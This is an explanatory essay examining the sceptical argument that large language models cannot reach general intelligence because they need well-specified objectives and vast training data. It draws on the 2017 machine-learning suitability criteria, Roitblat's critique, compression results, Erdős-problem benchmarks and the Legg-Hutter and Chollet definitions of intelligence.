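# Can large language models reach general intelligence while they still need a well-specified objective and vast training data?

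## The argument and where it comes from

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) lists books, web pages and source code as typical training material. These models now hold conversations, write software and solve mathematics olympiad problems. Several of the companies that make them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about whether language models can reach AGI.

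One sceptical argument draws on ideas that predate the current success of large language models. Sceptics say that machine learning works well when someone can specify exactly what counts as success and supply a great deal of data, but that people often have to use their intelligence without either. A woman who takes over a failing restaurant, for example, has no score that changes after each decision. She may not know at first whether the problem is the menu or the rent, and she has only one restaurant to learn from. If language models need a clear score and millions of examples, the sceptics conclude, they will not be able to do what she does, and larger models will fail for the same reason.

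Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Language models are statistical models fitted to data.
2. Their successes have required a well-specified objective and voluminous data.
3. General intelligence includes learning and acting where goals are unclear and data scarce.
4. Further scaling will not remove the two requirements.

Therefore, scaled language models will not be generally intelligent.

Here, an objective is "well-specified" if a computer can work out its value for any attempt and the resulting values rank attempts as the people who set the objective would want. "Scaling" means making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power, while keeping the method much the same.

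Dropping premise 1 would not change whether the conclusion follows. Premise 1 does make premise 4 more plausible, because if a model is fundamentally a fit to data, its need for so much data seems inherent rather than a flaw of early versions. Premise 4 is also the only prediction among the four, so it is the hardest to settle from what models have done so far.

### How developers build a language model

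A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its network contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which store whatever the model retains from training.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this across an enormous amount of text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, says the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the token the model has to predict.

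Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. The scores can come from people who say which answers they prefer. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) mentions this kind of feedback and training on computer code in explaining how recent models became capable of some forms of reasoning. The scores can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) described training against automatic checks as the major new stage that developers added in 2025.

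After that, developers normally freeze the weights and put the model into service. In each session, the user's messages, any attached documents and the model's own replies form one sequence of tokens, which the model draws on each time it writes the next token. So it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from a page that the user pastes in, and play by them, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. After the session ends, the model no longer has the rules unless somebody supplies them again.

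What a model needs during training is therefore a separate question from what it needs during a session. Premise 2 is about training, while Premise 3, read naturally, is about what a system can do when it meets a problem, which for a language model mostly means during a session. Much of the argument depends on whether anything connects what a model needs in training to what it can do in a session.

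### Eight criteria from 2017

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), an economist and a computer scientist, gave an early version of premise 2 in *What can machine learning do?*, where they examined which jobs machine learning would change. They listed eight criteria for identifying tasks suited to machine learning, mainly supervised learning, in which a system learns from pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as medical records and diagnoses. To set up a learning problem of this sort, they wrote, one must "fully specify the task, performance metric, and training experience". They thought AGI was still very far off, but they offered the criteria as a guide to the methods then dominant and expected other approaches to suit other tasks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric* describes a later project that used an expanded set of 23 items to score every job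 task in O*NET, a database of American occupations.

Sceptics about language models rely on two of the eight criteria, the need for large data sets (criterion 2) and the need for clear goals (criterion 3). Some of the other six have held up better over time than others.

Under criterion 1, a suitable task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, such as a photograph of a dog into the name of its breed. A language model still formally fits this description, since it takes in tokens and outputs probabilities for the next token. But people now use that one function to translate letters, draft contracts and find bugs, without defining any of these tasks in advance. The criterion therefore no longer limits which tasks are suitable.

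Criterion 4 ruled out long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense, and this is where the change is clearest. Karpathy reports that models trained against automatic checks learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, recounts in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that a Google model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

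Developers got past criterion 4, the bar on reasoning, by finding domains that met criteria 2 and 3 extremely well. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had already allowed an exception to criterion 4 for chess and Go, because a computer can simulate those games perfectly and so produce millions of correctly labelled examples. Mathematics and programming turned out to be similar, since developers can score any number of attempts against a known answer or a test. How developers got past the criterion matters more to the argument than the fact that they did, because a sceptic can fairly count their method as support for premise 2.

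Criterion 5 was that nobody should need a detailed explanation of the decision. A language model will explain any answer on request, so the old complaint that networks give answers without explanations no longer applies. The explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer, but general intelligence may not require it to. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell themselves noted that people cannot say how they recognise words from sounds.

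Criterion 6 was a tolerance for error, since a system that works by probabilities is rarely right every time. Developers have found a way around this for tasks where the output can be checked. Hassabis describes a model that translates a mathematical problem into formal language and revises its proof until it is verifiably correct. Errors remain in other tasks, and he says in the same interview that current systems can still fail at elementary mathematics when somebody rephrases the question.

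Criterion 7 was that the thing to be learned should not change quickly. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell gave spam filters as a case where learning keeps up, because new emails arrive faster than spammers change their methods. In-context learning has loosened this restriction, since a user can include current facts in the prompt of a model trained last year. But this does not change the model's weights, and Hassabis lists the lack of continual learning among the failings of current models. The part of the criterion that still applies concerns the supply of fresh data.

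Under criterion 8, the task should need no dexterity or mobility. In 2017 the two authors said the weak point was the mechanical hands, not the learning. Patel now blames the learning. He points out that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, so the arm is evidently good enough. AI systems, however, have not yet learned to do complex, open-ended physical work from millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. If he is right, criterion 8 still holds, but as an instance of criterion 2.

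So the eight criteria have mostly collapsed into the two that sceptics cite, and both of those are in dispute.

It is agreed that the successes used a great deal of data, but people dispute whether this has to continue and whether the data must come from people. The history of game-playing programs helps with the second question. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, a sceptical survey of neural networks as a route to AGI, recounts that the Go program AlphaGo learned from 30 million human moves, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. AlphaGo Zero did, however, play roughly 200 million games against itself. Sublime also describes AlphaStar, which beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II but could not adapt to maps outside the set it knew, something even weak human players do easily. None of these programs is a language model, so they only suggest what newer methods will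 need. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) still lists learning from limited data as an open challenge for language models.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell argued that machine learning works when people can describe the goal clearly, even if they cannot describe how to reach it. The AI researcher Jason Wei restated this point for reinforcement learning in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verification is easier if people agree on what a good solution is and a computer can check many solutions within seconds. Wei infers that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check, and he finds the prospect exciting. Sceptics accept the same pattern but question whether AI will also solve tasks that are hard to check.

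There is some evidence that "everything else" may be partly within reach. Bloomberg Law's *AI Could Double Productivity Within Decade, Top Researchers Say* (2025) reports that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell spoke at a January 2025 webinar about a National Academies report whose committee they had co-chaired. According to the article, AI may soon surpass people at producing documents and illustrations. No automatic test can determine whether a report is well written. If models do such work well, either training can use less precise objectives than the 2017 list implied, or skill carries over from tasks with more precise ones.

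### Hassabis's three tests

Nine years later, Hassabis gave criteria similar to the two in dispute when he told Manyika, a Google colleague, how his laboratory, one of the leading ones, chooses its problems. He said he looks for three things. The problem should involve searching a space of combinations too large to try one by one. There should be enough data to learn a model of that space, or a simulator that can generate more, and ideally both. And there should be a clear objective to maximise or minimise.

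Go passes easily because it has about 10^170 possible positions, a program can play itself without limit, and each game ends with a winner. Protein folding, the problem that made his company's AlphaFold system famous, passes more narrowly. An average protein could in principle take some 10^300 shapes, far too many to list, and biologists had determined about 150,000 structures over several decades of laboratory work. Hassabis calls that "just about enough data". He has every reason to stress what AI can do, yet his remark implies that a smaller archive might not have been enough.

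Still, a rule for picking good problems is weaker than premise 2, because it does not show that other problems are out of reach. Hassabis also limits his tests to "the AI techniques we have today", and AlphaFold is a specialised system, not a language model. When Manyika turns to general intelligence, Hassabis says that today's systems are not close to it, but that models like them will form the backbone of any future AGI. He calls whether scaling them is enough "an open empirical question", and would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were necessary, on the level of the transformer (the network design behind current language models). Hassabis, who is well placed to know, therefore treats neither premise 4 nor its denial as proven.

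### Roitblat's list

Roitblat (2025) draws the sceptic's conclusion in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. Neither the 2017 article nor the Hassabis interview contains it. He argues that AI has succeeded on well-structured problems, and that people do the hard part by first simplifying unstructured problems into ones with structure.

Roitblat lists what people and the machine each contribute. The human list has seventeen entries. People supply the training data and decide how to represent words as tokens. They choose the number and types of layers in the network, how the layers connect, and how much text the model can take in at once. They also set the training task and the measures of progress, give the feedback for reinforcement learning, select the problems worth solving, and write the prompt, which is the request that starts a session. The machine's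 list has one entry, parameter adjustment, which means changing the weights. Roitblat calls the difference "anthropogenic debt" and argues that no model can be generally intelligent until it can eliminate this debt by creating its own representations and evaluations. He adds that some problems can be solved only through a sudden change of viewpoint, which parameter adjustment cannot produce.

The lists are striking, but counting their entries is a poor way to apportion credit. A model does all its learning through the single item in the machine's column. Some items in the human column also seem irrelevant to intelligence. Children don't choose how many layers their cortex has or the rule by which their synapses change, and we don't consider them less intelligent for that.

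Other items on Roitblat's list are harder to dismiss. A child increasingly finds her own problems and judges whether she has solved them. If we remove everything on the list that evolution does for people, the remaining items are mainly the training task, the choice of problems, the measures of success and the data. These amount to the same two requirements as in premise 2.

Reinforcement learning has also made his columns harder to separate, because the model now produces part of its own training data. Patel describes it as a way of generating data, in which the model produces attempts, a checker finds the good ones, and the model trains on those. But Patel says people still have to supply the checker. They also have to supply large numbers of expert examples, because if the model never produces a correct solution, the checker has nothing to reward.

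One of Roitblat's illustrations concerns how a model is used rather than how it is trained. He cites a 2024 trial in which a language model working alone competed with physicians, some of whom could consult it. The researchers had refined the lone model's prompt over many rounds, whereas the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the prompt's author supplied the intelligence that made the difference. That seems too strong. A consultant who gets a careful briefing also does better than one who gets a hurried note, and we do not usually credit the diagnosis to the person who wrote the briefing. The trial does illustrate that models still depend on people after training ends, but needing a clear prompt is a different and milder dependence than needing trillions of tokens.

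### Two ways the argument can fail

Suppose we grant premise 3 and leave quarrels over the definition of general intelligence aside. The argument can still go wrong in two places.

Language models' need for a well-specified objective and vast training data may fade. Developers might find that larger models learn new skills from far fewer examples, or that training works with objectives much looser than a unit test. *From Grind to Grasp* discusses training objectives that assess qualities of a result as a whole, and warns that a model giving the feedback can itself miss weaknesses. If such methods worked well enough and improved with scale, premise 4 would be false. If they worked only with a new way of training, premise 4 would still hold, but it would matter less because it doesn't cover language models trained that way.

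The requirements may instead persist in training without limiting what the trained model can do. Patel reports in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that the laboratories themselves give this reply. Even if models in training are only a millionth as efficient with data as people are, developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. On this view, what matters is how quickly and generally the model learns within a session, and practice on millions of checkable tasks builds a general skill at making progress through errors and ambiguity. Someone who holds this view can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. To reach the conclusion, the sceptic must also assume, usually without saying so, that whatever a system needed in order to be trained, it also needs in order to act. That is false as a general principle. For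 example, pilots who train in simulators that score every landing can later land aeroplanes without a score.

The sceptic can instead make the more modest claim that skills learned on checkable tasks do not, in practice, carry over well to tasks that nobody can check. Patel himself has doubts of this sort. He points to computer use (ordinary work in websites and applications), where progress has been slower than in programming even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. One reason he offers is that a thousand copies of a model can practise on identical copies of a software project, but cannot all rehearse the same purchase on a real shop's website. Winning an election is even harder to practise, because the result comes after months and no campaign can run the same election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

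Computer use is evidence against easy transfer, because if skill carried over freely from programming, the gap would already have closed. Some transfer is still possible, and Patel expects the gap to shrink once models can build faithful copies of websites to practise on. He too considers the larger question open and empirical.

The two replies need different evidence. A model that learns a new game from one page of rules is evidence of what models can learn within a session, but not of whether training now needs less data. The trillions of tokens used to train that model, which sceptics often mention first, are also not enough to establish how it will cope with the restaurant.

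## What it means to call a language model a statistical model

Premise 1 of the sceptical argument is that language models are statistical models fitted to data. People can mean different things by this. They may mean only that developers made the model by fitting it to data, which is true. They may mean that the model stores only surface correlations, such as which words tend to occur near which, and researchers dispute that. Or they may mean that a model cannot produce anything its data do not contain, which anyone can test by giving it problems that nobody has solved.

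### Prediction and compression

At each step of pretraining, the training procedure looks up the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and assigns a penalty of −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is in nats. Suppose a text runs "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.105 nats. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.303 nats. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

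The next-token loss is the average penalty over a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the tokens of a two-token text, the loss is (0.105 + 2.303)/2, or 1.204 nats. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 100,000 possible tokens would have a loss of about 11.5 nats.

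Lowering this loss means compressing the text better. An efficient code uses short strings of bits for likely symbols and long strings for unlikely ones, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E. The ideal length for a symbol of probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a symbol with probability 1/8 takes three. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains how to turn a language model into a compressor on this principle. The sender and the receiver each hold a copy of the same model. At every position the two copies give the same probabilities, which fix the code, so the receiver can decode the next token. Arithmetic coding brings the whole message to within a couple of bits of the ideal length. That length is the loss multiplied by the number of tokens (with nats converted to bits), so halving the loss on a text also halves the size of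 the compressed file.

Greene tried this on news articles published a year after the release of the Qwen3 models he used, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the articles. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. A standard compression program, zstd, reduced the articles to 2.47 bits per byte. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 600 million weights, reduced them to 0.80, and one with 14 billion weights reduced them to 0.60. But the receiver also needs the model, and the smallest one takes up 600 megabytes, far too much to send with a one-megabyte file. Greene estimates that when the model's size is counted, the smallest model would beat zstd only on about 2.88 gigabytes of such text or more.

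The result for the news articles shows that the models had learned regularities that still held in the following year's news, so they were not simply looking up stored passages. It does not show which regularities they had learned, and many could be rules of grammar or journalistic clichés.

The statistician Weijie Su argues in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025) that language models are statistical models because their abilities depend heavily on their data and because they generate text at random, drawing each token according to its probability. Neither reason implies a limit on intelligence. A user could remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, without making the model more or less intelligent. Su concludes that statisticians have a lot to contribute to the field, not that the models must fall short. Reinforcement learning also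 fits the model to data, though the data include scores on the model's own attempts as well as text that people wrote.

### Surface correlations and internal models

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together sequences of words according to how words usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". The phrase became a famous slogan for the claim that models store only surface correlations.

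The training objective gives some reason to doubt this. For example, suppose a model is trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and receives only lists of moves. There are far too many possible games to store, and which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are. The surest way to a low loss is therefore to work out the position on the board from the moves.

Researchers trained a small transformer on this task and found that its internal activity represented the board. When they altered that representation in the middle of a game, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The network was evidently using the representation to choose its predictions, since altering a pattern that merely accompanied the position would not have had this effect. In a similar experiment with programs in Karel, a simple programming language, researchers found a representation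 of what the programs do. That network also wrote correct programs that were shorter on average than the ones in its training set.

These were toy networks, each with one narrow task. The best-known evidence for a commercial model comes from Anthropic, whose researchers traced some of the computation inside their own Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They reported that the model forms plans for text it has not yet written, works backwards from those plans, and uses quite general abstractions. They also thought that describing its mechanisms faithfully would take an overwhelmingly large causal diagram. They found planning in some of the model's behaviour, but much of the rest could still be shallow.

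The evidence on the other side comes from making a familiar task unfamiliar while keeping its form. As Science News reported in *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and several GPT models puzzles about strings of letters. If abcd becomes abce, what should ijkl become? Nearly everyone answers ijkm, and so did the models. Mitchell and Lewis then changed the order of the alphabet, for example by swapping b and u. In that alphabet b comes after t, so qrst should become qrsb. People still did well, but every GPT model became less accurate. The rule was the same, but unlike the normal alphabet, the altered one appears in almost no text.

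The GPT models in that experiment predate the training against automatic checks that developers added in 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence about current systems. Greene's figures are more recent but cruder evidence of the same sensitivity. He also compressed *Finnegans Wake*, a novel James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language. The larger Qwen3 model needed about three times as many bits per byte for the novel as for the news, while zstd needed only about a third more. The model's advantage over zstd is greatest on text that resembles most other text. These figures measure prediction, so they don't show that a model reasons worse about strange material.

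The two sets of findings are compatible. A doctor may understand how the heart works and still miss a disease she has never seen, because she relies on understanding in some cases and on familiarity in others. If a language model similarly relies on both, the claim that it learns only surface correlations is false. There is some evidence for the weaker claim that models become less reliable as tasks get further from their training data, and that claim is enough to support the sceptic's worry about unfamiliar problems.

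### Roitblat's chessboard

Language models regularly write sentences that are not in their training data, so the claim that a model cannot produce what its data do not contain is false if it is about sentences. Roitblat's more interesting version of the claim is about insight problems, which he thinks only a change of viewpoint can solve.

His example is the mutilated chessboard. A full board has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes can cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. Trial and error is hard because there are over 12 million ways to cover even the full board, and we cannot tell from a failed attempt whether we are getting closer. Counting colours is easier. Each domino covers one black square and one red one, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have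 the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover it. The same argument applies immediately to larger boards, where someone using trial and error would have to start again.

Roitblat accepts that a language model can give this answer, because people have explained it many times on the web. But he says that models could not solve insight problems that have no known answer. He thinks a model cannot switch from the approach its designers gave it to another unless they built that one in too. His 2025 prediction about insight problems is clear, and mathematicians keep long lists of unsolved problems on which to test it.

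### Problems that nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tracks them on a website. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 that were still open and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

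Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports how five AI models did on these problems. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI. Each model had one attempt per problem, with no internet access, up to 72 hours of working time and a computing budget of $300. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step. The checker also confirmed that the model had proved exactly the statement the researchers had set. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five.

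One of those five solutions has much in common with the chessboard argument. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, is that a network of n points joined by more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every possible tree of k points, as long as n is at least k. A tree is a connected network without loops.

The model's proof counts the ways to put the n points in a row, in any order, and mark one later point that has a line to the first. If the network has m lines, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this, where (n − 1)! is the number of ways to order n − 1 points. If the network lacks any tree of k points, a further argument, which builds the tree step by step, shows that there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. Together, these results give m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more lines than that must contain every tree of k points.

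Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". As with the dominoes, finding the right thing to count removes the need to examine the cases one by one. Mathematicians had proved many special cases over six decades, but not the whole conjecture. Proving it seems to be a clear example of an insight problem.

Almost every mathematician would score zero on these 68 problems, so a score of 2, though low, shouldn't be read like a mark on a human exam. The score may also understate what the model can do, because a proof can be much longer in Lean than in ordinary mathematical prose. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI result on the unit distance problem, whose proof took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single release by OpenAI, according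 to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

OpenAI announced that release on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It consisted of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, on 372 problems or groups of related results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reported that the model had faced roughly 4,000 problems, so the claimed success rate is about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

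It is still uncertain how many of these results are correct. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still listed three withdrawals and Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the results without Lean proofs.

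Even a Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement is true. Somebody must still confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians care about, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done so for the release. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows why such checks matter. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written proof did not correspond, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

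Epoch's handful of results is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's hundreds, because Epoch fixed the problems and their formal statements in advance. A handful is enough here because Roitblat said that models would not be able to do this at all.

### What a proof shows about the method

Roitblat has a reply in the same paper, where he argues that a correct answer on any test does not show how someone reached it. A student who passes an exam may have understood the subject or got hold of the answer key, so it is a logical fallacy to infer understanding from the pass.

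The obvious difficulty for this reply is that an unsolved problem has no answer key, but people are sometimes wrong about which problems are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom pointed out that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Lean would not have caught this mistake, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one.

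Recall is a much less likely explanation for the 68 problems. Specialists had worked on most of them for decades, and Epoch found that the training data of all the models it tested ended before any of the known solutions appeared. GPT-6 Astra also disproved one of the conjectures in all six of its attempts. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs. If the model had been recalling a forgotten paper, we would expect the same argument each time.

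The reply is stronger if the suspicion is that models recombine existing techniques. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an OpenAI release in August used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. Another OpenAI result, announced in October, proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. If so, the problem required sustained work more than a new approach. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may take some time to work out how much of their five solutions is new. But people also build most new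 mathematics out of old techniques, so Roitblat would have to say how much novelty insight requires, preferably before more proofs appear.

He would also have trouble attributing the proof to brute force, even though the models use a great deal of computing power. In his own account of insight, brute force can settle particular cases, but a general solution requires a new approach. The Erdős–Sós conjecture covers infinitely many networks, so no computer could have checked them all. A blind search through possible proofs would have got nowhere in the 20 hours this proof took, because there are too many possible pages of text to search even for a one-page proof. Something the model had learned must have guided it towards promising arguments, though whether we call that insight is partly a matter of taste.

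Roitblat predicted what models would be able to solve, so his prediction fails even though their method is uncertain. His point about tests is still a good objection to concluding from these results that the models are generally intelligent. People chose the 68 problems and stated them precisely, and a program could tell whether an attempt had succeeded, but the woman with the failing restaurant has none of these advantages.

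### Every learner is fitted to something

The remaining, plain meaning of premise 1 is that language models are fitted to data. This seems a poor reason for scepticism, because it would also rule out general intelligence in people. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same comparison in December 2022 when he wrote, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." A child learning to speak also adjusts the connections in her brain in response to what she hears, and some responses must count as better than others under some criterion, or she would never improve.

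A sceptic can fairly answer that a child's experience is different. Melanie Mitchell points out that babies acquire concepts first and the words for them later, whereas language models start with the words. Children also act on the world and see what happens. And no one knows exactly what criterion the brain's learning satisfies, or whether there is a single one. These differences may turn out to be important, but they concern what a learner is fitted to and how, which the word "statistical" does not describe.

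The objection also weakens the support that premise 1 seemed to give premise 4, the claim that scaling will not remove the two requirements. People are also fitted to experience, yet they learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model does. Fitting alone therefore cannot explain the need for trillions of tokens. The cause must be something more specific about how these models learn, and the sceptic has to show that it will persist as the models grow.

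## What counts as general intelligence

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that general intelligence includes learning and acting when goals are unclear and data is scarce. Researchers define general intelligence in several ways, and the premise is true by definition under some of these definitions and false, or at least unproven, under others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another.

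To compare the definitions, suppose that Nora, a human accountant, and Felix, a computer program, prepare tax returns equally well. Nora learned from twenty worked cases and Felix from twenty million, but a client who saw only the finished returns could not tell them apart. Then the tax law changes, and both have to work under rules that neither has seen.

### Reward in every environment

In Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), two AI researchers collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

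Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ(π) is the intelligence of agent π, where an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment takes those actions and returns observations, along with rewards between 0 and 1. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π is expected to collect in environment μ.

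K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that an intelligent agent expects simple explanations to be true, so the measure should reward that expectation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Under this weighting, real tax law counts for almost nothing because it takes a great many bits to describe. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but cannot serve as a practical test.

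The formula contains no term for how an agent came to be the way it is, so Nora and Felix score equally well on tax before the law changes. Legg and Hutter accept this sort of result even for a machine that looks up answers in an impossibly large table. They "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient", as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

They do take into account how fast an agent learns once it is in an environment. Suppose the new law is an environment with a thousand returns, each worth a reward of 0.001 if correct. If Nora gets the first twenty wrong and the rest right, she collects 0.98. If Felix needs a million returns before he gets any right, he collects nothing. But if he learns the new rules as quickly as Nora, they tie again, whatever he needed in training.

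This conflicts slightly with Legg and Hutter's earlier claim in the same paper that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience, not intelligence. By that standard, Felix's good work under the old law should earn him less credit than Nora's. But the formula gives them equal credit because it starts counting only when the agent enters the environment.

Legg and Hutter assume a reward in every environment. They use it to tell an agent its goal without assuming that the agent understands language. The agent still has to work out what earns the reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the money if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, the player has to notice and change policy.

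The woman with the failing restaurant has a harder problem, because no one sends her a reward. Legg and Hutter concede that rewards for particular agents are not built into the universe, and that people interpret their own situation, as when they feel pain on touching something hot. They say a separate system that interprets events and assigns the reward would be more accurate, but they include it in the environment for convenience. Their measure therefore covers agents that do not know how to succeed, but it does not measure the ability to decide what success would be. If "unclear goals" in premise 3 means not knowing what would count as success, the premise is false on their definition.

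### Skill for a given amount of experience

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that high skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) illustrates this with a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, the program gives the response stored with the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but it could not handle anything much different from what it had stored.

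Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It was also trained on only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

So he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task contributes roughly this amount to a system's score:

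(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalisation difficulty, measured from 0 to 1, is how far the behaviour the task demands differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. Priors are the share of the solution the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. The full formula takes an expected value over possible courses of training, weights each task by how much we value it, and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

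For the old tax law, suppose both accountants reach a skill of 1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and each started with a tenth of the solution. Nora took in the other nine tenths the first time she saw it, so her score is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. Felix had to receive the same information eleven times, so his experience is 9.9 and his score is 0.5/(0.1 + 9.9), or 0.05. By this measure, Nora is ten times as intelligent as Felix, although their work is equally good.

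Chollet counts only information that bears on the task and that the learner has not yet absorbed, so although Felix saw a million times as many cases, his score is not a million times lower. Millions of cases about farm subsidies, for example, would not count against his ability to do returns for dentists. For the same reason, the ratio of a language model's trillions of training tokens to the far smaller number of words a child hears does not measure how much less intelligent the model is.

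When the law changes, a Felix who needs another million cases to adapt is less intelligent than one who adapts at once, by both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's. The two measures can differ on the Felix who adapts at once. If he does so only because some of his twenty million cases happened to resemble the new rules, Chollet counts that head start among his priors, which lowers his score. Under Chollet's measure, a system that could already do a task before any training on it would get almost no credit.

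On Chollet's account, the part of Premise 3 about data is therefore close to true by definition. The part about goals depends on which tasks we include. Every task in his framework has a scoring function, as every environment does in Legg and Hutter's, but the learner need not see the scores, and feedback may be delayed, partial or missing. Whether a system that depends on constant feedback scores badly will depend on how many tasks lack it. Chollet's own benchmark, ARC, the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzles in which a test-taker sees about three solved examples and has to infer the task.

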